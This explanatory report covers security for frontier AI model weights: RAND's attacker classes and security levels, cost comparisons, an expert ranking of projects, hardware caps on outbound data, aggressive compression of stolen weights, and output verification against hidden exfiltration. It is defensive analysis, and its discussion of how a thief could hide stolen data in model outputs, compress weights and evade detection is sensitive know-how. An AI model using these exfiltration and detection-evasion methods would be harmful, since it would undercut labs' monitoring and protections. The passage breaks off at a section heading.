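# Cost-effective security for frontier AI model weights at the highest level

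## What are model weights, and what would top-tier security have to stop?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. They encode all of the model's abilities, so anyone who loads them into the right software has the whole model. Developers store them as ordinary computer files, which take up terabytes for a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time).

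A copied file works exactly as well as the original, and the thief avoids nearly all of the cost of making it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organisation RAND (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Besides the files, a thief needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which a skilled thief may be able to infer from the files. The developer can't monitor how a stolen copy is used, because its monitoring runs on its own servers. It can't recall the copy either. Nevo and colleagues count one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly,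 citing models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

The copy is still worth somewhat less than the original because it is a snapshot. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up about protecting research ideas, explains that stolen weights give an adversary a working model at once, with no further research, while a stolen training method helps with every later model the adversary builds. For that reason, the paper considers some ideas more valuable than any single model. A lab with perfect security for its weights could therefore still lose valuable research ideas.

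### Why a big file is easier to guard than an idea

One reason to start with weights is that they are easier to protect. Moving terabytes takes time and bandwidth, so a defender can measure and block the transfer, whereas an engineer can simply remember an architecture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ideas lack a natural "size defense". Their example is the transformer's attention mechanism, the idea underlying modern language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

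Access to weights is also easier to restrict. Many researchers and engineers need to know how a model is built, and that knowledge spreads through code, documents and conversation, but far fewer need to read the weights. Most work on a model involves sending it inputs and getting outputs back, so a lab can put the weights behind an interface that answers queries without releasing them. Training data is poorly suited to this protection because much of it comes from public sources.

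Model weights have to be in use to earn anything. A lab trains them, experiments on them, runs them for its own staff and serves them to customers over the internet, and it may also let another organisation run them on that organisation's machines. Protecting weights while millions of people query them is much harder than locking away an unused file, which is a solved problem. Most of the expense at the higher security levels comes from trying to keep the weights both secure and in use.

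### RAND's attackers and levels

This vocabulary comes from Nevo and colleagues, who wanted labs and governments to be able to discuss the same threats. They interviewed 32 people: current and former senior staff at frontier AI companies, security specialists from industry and the US national security agencies, and two experts on insider threats, meaning theft by people with legitimate access. From the interviews and published cases, they compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They included a vector if its real-world use was documented, if several experts vouched for uses that never became public, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was emerging but likely.

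The attack vectors fall into nine categories. Four cover conventional hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a forgotten, less protected copy. Another covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The rest are eavesdropping and other unusual ways to reach data, physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. An organisation with excellent defences against eight categories and poor defences against the ninth is still open to theft, because many of the vectors work independently.

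Nevo and colleagues then defined five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), by the resources behind a single operation. They also defined five matching security levels, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | A system at this level should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1), including hobbyists and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
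| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) making a moderate effort | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with real access and far fewer resources |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
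| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources built up over decades |

An OC5 operation, the last row in the table, has about a thousand people in hacking, espionage and physical operations, with expertise years ahead of anything public. It can spend years on one target, with a budget of up to a billion dollars, a hundred times the OC4 limit. It also has legal cover and can intercept communications on the networks that carry them. Even the strongest states run only a handful of OC5 operations at a time, but Nevo and colleagues think those states can mount an OC4 operation more than a hundred times a year.

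A state builds hacking tools and access once and then reuses them, so an attack that looks expensive may add little to what it has already spent. These budgets therefore shouldn't be read as the price of a single break-in. This matters for any argument that security has made theft cost more than the weights are worth.

The definitions also use weaker wording at the highest level. Systems at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" their attackers, but an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. The weaker wording seems honest, and it means that even a lab that meets SL5 has no guarantee of stopping these operations.

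### What each level adds

For each level, RAND published a benchmark, which lists the measures a system at that level would probably need at a minimum. The SL2 benchmark is mostly good corporate practice applied without gaps. Weights are stored only on servers, not laptops, a dedicated system manages the encryption keys, and outside reviewers test the defences. The benchmark doesn't cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at SL2.

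SL3 adds defences against insiders. Staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and the lab runs a programme to detect employees who might steal the weights. SL3 is also the first level to require defence in depth, which means independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces another. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

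Defenders need so many layers because of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware that the vendor and the wider security community have not yet found or fixed. No patch exists for them, so keeping systems up to date doesn't help. A skilled criminal group may have one or two, but a state can have many, so a defender facing a state has to assume that any given layer may already be broken.

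RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore relies on hardware rather than software for protection at the critical points. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs by processing them in an area that the rest of the machine cannot read. Under the benchmark, the lab also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity.

SL5 goes further. Outside of production use, the system holding the weights must be air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside world. Key hardware components need formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design does what it should. The lab also has to defend against side channels, which are unintended physical traces of a computation, such as its timing or electromagnetic emissions. An attacker who records these traces can sometimes work out the secret data. SL4 already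 requires basic shielding, and SL5 adds noise and deliberate delays. Software and hardware must come from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable supplier. If something breaks inside the isolated network, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to fix it, even if a critical service is down.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Some of the necessary products did not exist, particularly for models that serve customers over the internet. Nevo and colleagues suggested that developing and deploying the critical measures might take about five years.

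The experts behind these lists agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They disagreed about whether capping outbound data works at all, and about whether the number of people with access to the weights has to fall to a few dozen or fewer. They also agreed more on which measures belong in each benchmark than on which ones improve security most, which makes it harder to decide how to spend a limited budget.

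### The attacks that only states can mount

Nevo and colleagues also scored every vector for every attacker class, from 1 (up to a 20% chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (over 80%). They counted an operation as a success if it brought the attacker materially closer to the weights, even if several steps remained. They assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus the relevant defence when the vector was an attack on a particular defence. OC3 attackers score a 5 on two of the 38 vectors, OC4 attackers on nine and OC5 attackers on twenty.

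The scores feed directly into the levels. A measure against a given vector enters at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it, so vectors that only states can use are the ones that force a lab to buy things it would otherwise never need. Nevo and colleagues count eight of these in their text: infeasible for OC1 to OC3, feasible for OC4 or OC5. Their table actually has nine that fit:

- deliberate backdoors in the products that control access
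- reconstructing a model from its outputs
- side-channel attacks
- slipping past physical access controls
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-in
- military takeover
- getting an agent hired
- gaining leverage over the organisation itself

Defending against the attacks on this list takes guarded buildings, special hardware, trusted suppliers and vetted staff, and faster patching does little to help. All four are slow and expensive to acquire, which is a large part of why costs climb so steeply after SL3.

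It explains the step from SL4 to SL5 less well. Eight of the nine vectors are already feasible for OC4 (which may be where the figure of eight comes from), and only military takeover first appears at OC5, with a score of 2. The main change at OC5 is that the same attacks work more often. The scores for getting an agent hired and for slipping past physical controls both rise from 3 to 5. The score for reaching into an air-gapped network rises from 2 to 4, which means the experts gave a top state operation better than even odds of succeeding. A lab moving from SL4 to SL5 is therefore mostly paying for stronger versions of defences it has already begun to build.

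These numbers are rough syntheses of expert opinion, which diverged most on OC4 and OC5. They may well be too low, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the large majority of the top-end attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores also describe 2024. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's later proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If so, attackers other than states will become able to use some of the vectors that only states could use in 2024.

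### From a framework to a standard

The SL5 Task Force set out to write a standard that a security team could use to build a data centre. RAND had not intended its benchmarks as a standard, and a team could not build from them. The task force began in March 2025 as a non-profit project within the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a small core team working with a technical group of about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data centre operators.

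The result is the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of 43 controls in ten families. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. This means it selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to the infrastructure of a frontier AI lab, so labs and auditors don't have to learn a new scheme. The full catalogue has 1,014 active controls and enhancements, according to the *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services.

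The Standard is short because it covers only what a lab must plan years ahead, such as constructing facilities, procuring hardware and building a workforce. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, and argues that nobody can retrofit these things quickly once the need is obvious. It also acknowledges that some requirements come close to what only governments can do today, and that governments may have to get involved.

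The aim is mainly to give a lab the option of moving to SL5. The lab would do the slow work now, run at a lower level, and be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding that it needs to. (*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an overview by the SL5 Task Force, gives the window as three to six months.) This makes the early spending easier to defend to a lab that doubts it will ever face an OC5 operation, though the buildings and hardware cost the same even if the lab never switches.

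The Standard is still a first draft. Version 0.1 dates from March 2026 and was updated on 4 June, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs. These trials may eventually produce real figures for cost and lost productivity. For now, a lab can use a control's place in the Standard to see how early it would have to start work on that control, but not to judge how much protection it would get for the money.

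## How can protection per unit of cost be compared?

To compare security measures, a lab needs to know what each one costs and how much it lowers the chance of theft. There are at least five kinds of cost, and most never appear on an invoice. A measure's effect on the chance of theft depends on what the lab has already protected, so the same measure can be nearly worthless to one lab and very cost-effective for another.

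### Five kinds of cost

Spending on equipment, construction and salaries is the easiest cost to count. Computing overhead, the share of a lab's computing power that a security measure uses up, can be converted into money fairly directly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Each 1% of its capacity lost to security therefore costs about $85 million a year.

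Some proposals would use up much more than 1%. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a research agenda from the AI security company Irregular, RAND and others, discusses a secure weight module, a proposed tamper-resistant device that stores the weights and runs the model without ever releasing the weights. It suggests aiming for a performance loss of less than 10%. If a whole gigawatt ran at a 10% loss, the loss would cost $850 million a year, though a lab could reduce this by protecting only the machines that run its most sensitive models.

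Slower research is much harder to price. Engineers wait for approvals, or give up an experiment because the secure system doesn't support it. On a larger scale, the SL5 Task Force's draft requires big transfers between weight enclaves (the small, isolated parts of the network that are allowed to access the weights directly) to travel on encrypted physical media. The task force concedes that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. Among the experts RAND interviewed in 2024, the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were the ones likely to hurt productivity, collaboration and culture. The experts' estimates of the costs varied as much as their estimates of the benefits.

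Google's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends security level 3 for models that speed up AI research and cites "substantial innovation costs" as a reason not to go higher. For models that could automate that research, Google recommends level 4 despite those costs.

Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, while SL5 would take at least five years and active help from national security agencies. Chips account for much of the lead time. The SL5 Task Force warns that labs must approach chip vendors while they are still designing the hardware, because a lab can't influence a finished design.

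*The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of data centre economics, estimates that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over $5 million per megawatt. At Epoch AI's rate, that is about as much as six years of 10% overhead, though the comparison is loose because one figure is lost value and the other is spending. The estimate gives a rough price for waiting until the security is ready, which a lab pays only if its data centre stands idle in the meantime.

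The fifth kind of cost is coordination, the cost of getting vendors, governments or rival labs to act. Google's framework says the whole frontier AI field must adopt level 4 for models that automate AI research. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes cases in which a system's reliability depends on everyone's total effort from weakest-link cases, in which it depends on whoever makes the least effort. Model theft looks closer to a weakest-link case when several labs hold similar models, because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. One lab's spending then protects that lab's own lead but may do little to stop a thief from getting the capability.

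### A worked example with three routes

Attackers choose among routes, so no security measure has a fixed value. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker tries three routes to steal the weights: remote intrusion, which succeeds with probability 0.5, recruiting an insider (0.3), and tampering with hardware in the supply chain (0.1). The routes are assumed to be independent, meaning that success or failure on one doesn't change the odds on another. The theft fails only if every route fails, which has probability 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.315, so the attacker gets the weights with probability 0.685.

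Suppose the lab closes the supply-chain route completely. The probability of theft falls by 3.5 percentage points, to 1 − (0.5 × 0.7) = 0.65. The drop is smaller than the 10% chance that the route works, because an attacker who could have got in through the hardware would usually have got in some other way. Closing a route lowers the probability of theft by the probability that it is the only one that works, which here is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.035.

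The result changes once the lab has dealt with the other two routes.

| What the lab has already done | Probability of theft | Saved by closing the supply-chain route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.5% | 3.5 points |
| Cut remote intrusion to 0.05 | 40.2% | 6.7 points |
| Cut remote intrusion and insider theft to 0.05 each | 18.8% | 9.0 points |

The prices in this example are also invented. If the lab spends $30 million to cut remote intrusion from 0.5 to 0.05, it gains 28 points at about $1 million each. If closing the supply-chain route costs $90 million, each point costs about $26 million when the lab does it first and $10 million when it does it last. The lab should therefore start with the measures that cost least per point, and the more expensive ones gain value as those take effect. But closing the supply-chain route can never save more than 10 points, however well the lab defends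 everything else.

This ranks the measures by value, which isn't the order in which to start them. Suppose the two cheaper measures take a year and the supply-chain work takes four. A lab that finishes the cheaper measures before starting the supply-chain work spends an extra year at 18.8% instead of 9.8%. RAND generally advises labs to finish one security level before investing in the next, but it makes a similar exception for labs that have to climb several levels within a few years. They should identify the slow measures from the higher levels and start them in parallel.

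### Where the independence assumption fails

Real attackers may get only one try. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* (Abdallah, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2020) models a network as assets joined by links, each with a probability that an attack along it succeeds. A path's chance of success is the product of its links' probabilities. In this model, the attacker takes the path most likely to succeed, and a failure at any step leads to detection and removal.

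Under that rule, the lab in the example starts with a theft probability of 0.5, the figure for remote intrusion. Closing the supply-chain route doesn't reduce the risk at first, because the attacker would never choose it. After the lab has cut the other two routes to 0.05 each, hardware tampering becomes the attacker's best path, and closing it halves the risk from 0.10 to 0.05. The numbers are the same if success is perfectly correlated across routes, so that anyone able to tamper with the hardware could also have broken in remotely. A state that can spend years on one target would probably try more than one route but not all of them. Whether the attacker tries one route or all of them, expensive measures become more valuable after the other routes have been secured.

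Attack routes also share steps. RAND notes that scoring attack vectors one at a time ignores an attacker's ability to chain them. For example, a bribed employee might plug in a device that opens the network to remote intrusion. A rule that keeps such devices out of the building would make both routes harder.

The ordering rule does not hold for a measure at a point that every route has to pass. Suppose a control on outgoing data stopped half of all thefts, however the thief got in. It would reduce the original 68.5% to about 34%, a bigger reduction than closing the remote route altogether (31.5 points). If the lab added it after the other two measures, the reduction would be only 9.4 points. Such a measure is worth most when it is added first, even at a fairly high price.

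The probabilities also change because attackers respond to defenses. In a well-known model by Gordon and Loeb, a defender spends money to make a breach less likely, and the attacker makes no decisions. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel, 2022) adds a rational attacker who also weighs costs against gains. The defender's best level of spending is then generally substantially higher. It can also jump as the system's initial vulnerability changes, so a small error in estimating that vulnerability can lead to a very different budget. In the three-route example, an attacker blocked elsewhere might put more effort into hardware and raise the chance of success there from 0.1 to 0.2. Closing that route would then save 18 points, twice the earlier figure.

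Even a manager with the right numbers may misjudge them. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, and Abdallah and colleagues build this into their model with a standard formula:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here p is the true probability, w(p) is how large it feels, and α runs from just above 0 (strong distortion) to 1 (none). With α at 0.5, a probability of 0.5 feels like 0.43 and a probability of 0.1 feels like 0.22. The hardware route then seems half as dangerous as remote intrusion, when it is a fifth as dangerous. Abdallah and colleagues show that defenders with this bias can spend in ways that leave their assets more vulnerable. A lab that has just read about exotic state attacks could easily make this mistake.

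Good estimates of the true probabilities are scarce. RAND's scores for its attack vectors come closest, but they are too coarse to multiply together, and they count partial progress as success. Large organisations in other fields have the same problem. RAND's *A Methodology for Quantifying the Value of Cybersecurity Investments in the Navy* found "no silver bullet" for estimating vulnerability, losses or the benefit of a particular investment, and uses simple risk matrices instead.

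### The 2026 expert ranking

Expert judgment is the usual substitute for missing data. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues published a ranking of 68 possible AI security projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness. They began with five interviews and a list of 60 ideas. Then 14 experts (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) met at a workshop, added ideas, and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts scored the effort each project would take. Two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each project, counting only work large enough to make substantial progress.

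The formula combines the three inputs:

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If three groups already work on a problem, the formula gives a fourth group a quarter of the credit, assuming all four contribute equally.

Before averaging the importance ratings, Gekker and colleagues converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. They say this matches the wording of the guide the raters used.

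Five of the projects directly concern protecting weights. The last column below is importance divided by cost-effectiveness, which gives the formula's denominator.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied effort × (existing efforts + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols for assessing and auditing security | 36.83 | 1.74 | about 21 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks) | 18.00 | 1.27 | about 14 |
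| Government background checks for sensitive staff | 24.20 | 0.48 | about 50 |
| Secure weight module (listed as a "secure enclave for weights") | 35.54 | 0.03 | about 1,200 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | about 2,100 |

The last two figures are rough because the published scores are rounded to two decimal places. A score of 0.02 could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, so the figure for confidential computing could be between about 1,700 and 2,800. The figure for the secure weight module could be between about 1,000 and 1,400. The two could therefore be almost equally cost-effective, or the module could be more than twice as cost-effective.

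Rounding can't explain the gap between assessment and confidential computing, though. Experts rated confidential computing slightly more important, yet assessment comes out roughly 70 to 115 times as cost-effective, so the whole difference comes from the formula's denominator. The score tables list neither the effort scores nor the number of existing projects, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes to the figure of 2,100. Gekker and colleagues say the number of existing projects had the least influence of the three inputs, which suggests that effort is the main reason.

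### Why the ranking is not a shopping list

The score estimates what the field would gain from one more project, so it is useful to a funder choosing a grant or a researcher choosing a topic, but less suited to a lab deciding what to install. For example, a project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 10 scores 4.0 if no one is working on it, but only 0.4 if nine groups already are. For a lab that wants to buy the finished product, those nine groups make it more likely that something is on sale and that it works.

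Confidential computing is an example. Gekker and colleagues describe Microsoft's joint work with OpenAI, Amazon's joint work with Anthropic, and products from several chip makers. This activity lowers the score for a new project in the area, but it also makes the technology easier for a lab to adopt.

The definitions of cost differ too. Gekker and colleagues define cost as the overall effort of carrying out a project, including organisational complexity and coordination. This combines several of the five kinds of cost into one number. It seems to leave out the overhead and slower research that a lab would face every year afterwards, which could easily be the larger part of the cost of the SL5 measures.

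A high score also doesn't mean that a project stops any thefts by itself. The most cost-effective project, at 2.29, is a public hub for security guidance and training materials, which has an importance of only 8.75. Assessment protocols don't close any of the three routes in the worked example either, but they can help a lab find out which route has a probability of 0.5. This may be very valuable to a lab that would otherwise have spent its money on the wrong route.

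### How far to trust the scores

Because the panels were small and the scale was steep, one vote could change a project's average considerably. With 14 raters, changing one 4 to a 5 raises a project's average importance by 6.4 points, or by more if some raters left that project blank, as the rules allowed. Only 5.9 points separate assessment from confidential computing, so a single changed vote could reverse their order.

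The importance figure is roughly the percentage of raters who gave a 5, as working backwards from the averages shows. Eleven raters, four giving a 5 and seven a 4, would produce exactly the 42.73 for confidential computing. Twelve raters, four giving a 5, four a 4, two a 3 and two a 2, would produce exactly the 36.83 for assessment. If those were the votes, the four raters who thought assessment only moderately important or less barely affected its score.

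Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the steep scale may amplify extreme ratings, that the small panels make the results sensitive to individual judgments, and that recruiting through professional networks may have biased the sample. But the scale hardly affects the contrast between assessment and confidential computing, because their importance scores are so close. The broad finding that protocols and specifications take far less effort than secure hardware is also plausible, though the exact order within either group deserves little weight.

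*Expert Survey* (2025), another small survey, covers research priorities in AI reliability and security and uses an ordinary five-point scale. Confidential computing received 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability, meaning how readily further work could make progress, from seven raters. Weight security and key management received 4.50 and 3.25 from four raters. Access control and interface hardening, also rated by four people, received the highest importance of the three (4.75) and the lowest tractability (2.75). So confidential computing looks like the most tractable of these areas, although it does badly on cost-effectiveness in the 2026 ranking. The two surveys measure different things, and with four to seven raters the differences in tractability may be noise. The importance ratings are more reassuring because all three are 4.5 or higher.

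Another concern is that some of the authors have a financial interest in the results. Two of them co-founded Irregular and hold equity in it. The company sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming to frontier labs and governments, and assessment protocols and red-teaming specifications rank second and third out of 68 projects on cost-effectiveness. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all of this and states that its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services.

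To address the conflicts of interest, RAND recruited independent reviewers with no financial interest in the organisations affected. It gave them the full disclosure and asked whether the method could systematically favour the conflicted parties and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This review is a serious safeguard, and outside experts supplied the importance and effort scores. However, the disclosure does not include the reviewers' answers to these questions.

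The step most open to bias is probably the count of existing work. Gekker and colleagues had to decide which efforts were large enough to include, and counting one effort instead of none halves a project's score. They also relied mostly on public sources, which they admit may undercount areas where much of the activity is private. Assessments and red-teaming for AI labs are largely done under private contracts. If the count missed many such efforts, the two projects closest to Irregular's business would look more cost-effective than they are, even if no one intended it. Publishing the effort scores and the list of existing projects would let others check.

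## How much does limiting outbound data buy?

An outbound cap is a hardware-enforced limit on how much data can leave a protected system per unit of time. It works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while most of its answers are short text. A connection fast enough to deliver the answers can be far too slow for stealing the weights. How much protection the cap gives depends on a few numbers that a lab can measure or choose.

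### How a slow connection protects a large file

The lab first moves every system that reads the weights into a weight enclave and closes all of the enclave's network connections except one. On that connection it installs a device that can't send data faster than a fixed rate, whatever the computers behind it try to do. The limit has to be in hardware because an attacker who controlled those computers could switch off a software limit. Even an attacker who has defeated every other defence then has to send the weights out over the slow connection, which takes

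time = size of the weights / usable outbound rate

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB and the enclave produces 1 billion tokens of output a day. All the numbers in this example are invented. At 2 bytes per token, the output comes to 2 GB a day, or about 185 kilobits per second. If the lab caps outbound data at that rate, a thief who takes over the whole connection needs 500 days to copy the weights. The same cap lets 1,000 researchers each receive a million tokens a day, which is far more than anyone can read, though a team of AI agents could easily use more.

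If the thief can compress the weights 16-fold, the copy shrinks to 62.5 GB and the theft takes 31 days. If the lab also checks the output closely enough that stolen data can make up only 1% of it, the time rises to about 3,100 days, or more than eight years.

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard requires a cap of this kind on every weight enclave, as a hard limit that still applies if nobody detects the theft. Labs have to choose the rate based on the size of the model and the attackers they expect, and the draft lists the exact thresholds as an open question. The standard also places the enclave inside a larger network that has no outside connections, so a thief would have to get the weights past the cap and then across an air gap.

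That design suits a lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research, the draft's primary use case. A lab that serves the same model to the public has to rely on the cap without the air gap. Most published research is about this harder case.

### What the extra time is worth

A cap on outbound data can slow a theft, but the thief still gets the weights if nobody intervenes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) distinguishes between thefts that finish before anyone can react, thefts that take days or weeks and may give a response team time to step in, and thefts so slow that the model may be obsolete by the end. A cap is useful if it moves a theft from the first group into either of the others.

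Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model of the race between thief and defender. The defender has the same small chance p of noticing the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They set p at 0.1%, which they call highly situational. Applied to the 1 TB example, the formula gives these results:

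| Case | Time needed | Chance of success if p = 0.1% | Chance of success if p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 500 days | 61% | 0.7% |
| 16-fold compression | 31 days | 97% | 73% |
| 16-fold compression, hidden data limited to 1% of output | about 3,100 days | 4% | almost zero |

A cap does little for a lab that rarely notices intruders. If the daily chance of detection, p, is 0.1%, even a theft lasting 500 days succeeds more often than not. When p is small, the chance of success depends almost entirely on p multiplied by the theft's length in days, T, so doubling p helps about as much as halving the cap. Better monitoring may well be cheaper, since a lower cap also restricts legitimate work. The model assumes that p stays the same however much data the thief sends each day, a weakness Brown and colleagues acknowledge.

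An OC5 attacker might avoid detection altogether. In that case, the lab has to set the cap so low that copying the weights takes longer than they stay valuable. If the lab retires the model and deletes its weights before the copy is complete, the thief has only a fragment, which Brown and colleagues assume is worth far less than the whole.

### How small a stolen copy can be

Labs already compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply. A thief can compress them further, because he or she can repair the stolen copy afterwards with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tested how much further on two small open-weight Qwen2 models. They scored the repaired models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing scores about 25%.

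| Model and original score | Bits per weight after compression | Reduction from 16 bits | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (56.5) | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B (70.5) | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 16-fold compression comes from the middle result for the smaller model, although 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The repair took 1 billion tokens of training, around 0.01% of what the model's developer had used. Brown and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, and it scored no better than guessing, so the abilities must have survived in the compressed copy.

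The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 11-fold compression. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as much as the smaller model, so the loss may be due more to the limited training than to the model's size. A state that had stolen a frontier model would presumably have the resources to repair it better.

The paper's abstract gives a range of 16-fold to 100-fold compression with minimal trade-offs, but the evidence for the upper end is weak. It comes partly from Llama-3-70B, a larger model that Brown and colleagues suggest might shrink 160-fold. For that model, they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully test its abilities. They also didn't test a model near the size of current frontier models, or any long, multi-step tasks, which may suffer more from compression than exam questions do.

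For setting a cap, 16-fold compression seems a sensible planning assumption, with some margin because compression methods will probably improve. If 160-fold compression proved possible, the 500 days in the example would fall to three. These ratios all assume weights stored at 16 bits each. If a lab's 1 TB file already uses 4 bits per weight, compressing it to 1 bit per weight shrinks it only fourfold, and the theft takes 125 days instead of 31.

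Brown and colleagues also tried to make weights harder to compress, but gained only 3% to 10%, which would add one to three days to a 31-day theft. They had more success with a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the lab stored that particular copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer of a model and survived a short round of further training, though they didn't test it against deliberate removal. For almost no money, a lab could use the watermark to identify which of its sites had leaked, though this wouldn't slow the theft. The lab would first have to get hold of the stolen copy, which might never happen if a state used the model in secret.

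### Checking what the answers carry

A capped connection still has to carry the model's answers, and an attacker who controls the machine producing them could hide stolen data in them. Rinberg and colleagues studied how to limit the amount of hidden data. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using a starting number called a seed. If the lab records the seed, it can rerun the query on a separate, trusted machine and should get almost exactly the same answer. In their experiments, only about 2% of tokens could legitimately differ, because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. An attacker could use only those tokens to hide data without risking discovery.

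They tested four open-weight models with roughly 3 billion to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, hidden data could make up less than 0.5% of the output, which slows a theft at least 200-fold. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model through about a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one.

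The 0.5% is the most any hiding method could achieve against the check on those prompts, so a real thief would probably manage less. But the 200-fold slowdown is relative to a thief who can use the whole output. Brown and colleagues assume that a thief who has to keep the text looking normal can use at most 10% of it. The check would slow that thief by a factor of about 20, though the comparison is rough because the two papers count output differently.

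There are other reasons for caution. An attacker would choose prompts for which honest answers vary more than usual, and Rinberg and colleagues say it's still unclear how much this would help. They also didn't test speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up models. And they give the false-positive rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the method's scores do, an enclave producing a billion tokens a day would raise 10 million false flags at the higher rate or 100,000 at the lower. In both cases the lab has to combine flags across users or machines before a person looks at them, and the paper leaves the rule to each lab.

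The computing cost looks manageable. A model has to write an answer token by token but can check a finished one in a single pass, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. Checking every answer would therefore take a fifth to a third as much computing as producing them. For a gigawatt data centre that only answered queries, this comes to $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion a year at Epoch AI's rate. Checking a random 1% of answers would cost $17 million to $28 million a year.

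Even 1% may overestimate the share of outbound traffic a thief could use unnoticed. Rinberg and colleagues consider a service that sends out 1 TB of text a day in messages of about 2 KB, or 500 million messages. If 1% of the messages carried stolen data, a random sample of 0.02% would contain about 1,000 of them. But sampling only detects a theft in progress. To block suspicious answers before they leave, a lab would have to check every answer and make users wait.

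These figures leave out the cost of keeping the checking system trustworthy, which may be the larger part of the total. The method relies on an uncompromised checking machine, logs that nobody can alter, and a random sample that the attacker can't predict. An attacker who has taken over the main servers may well be able to reach the checking machine too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the checks on separate hardware, possibly almost entirely offline, and they present the method mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4.

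### Choosing the rate
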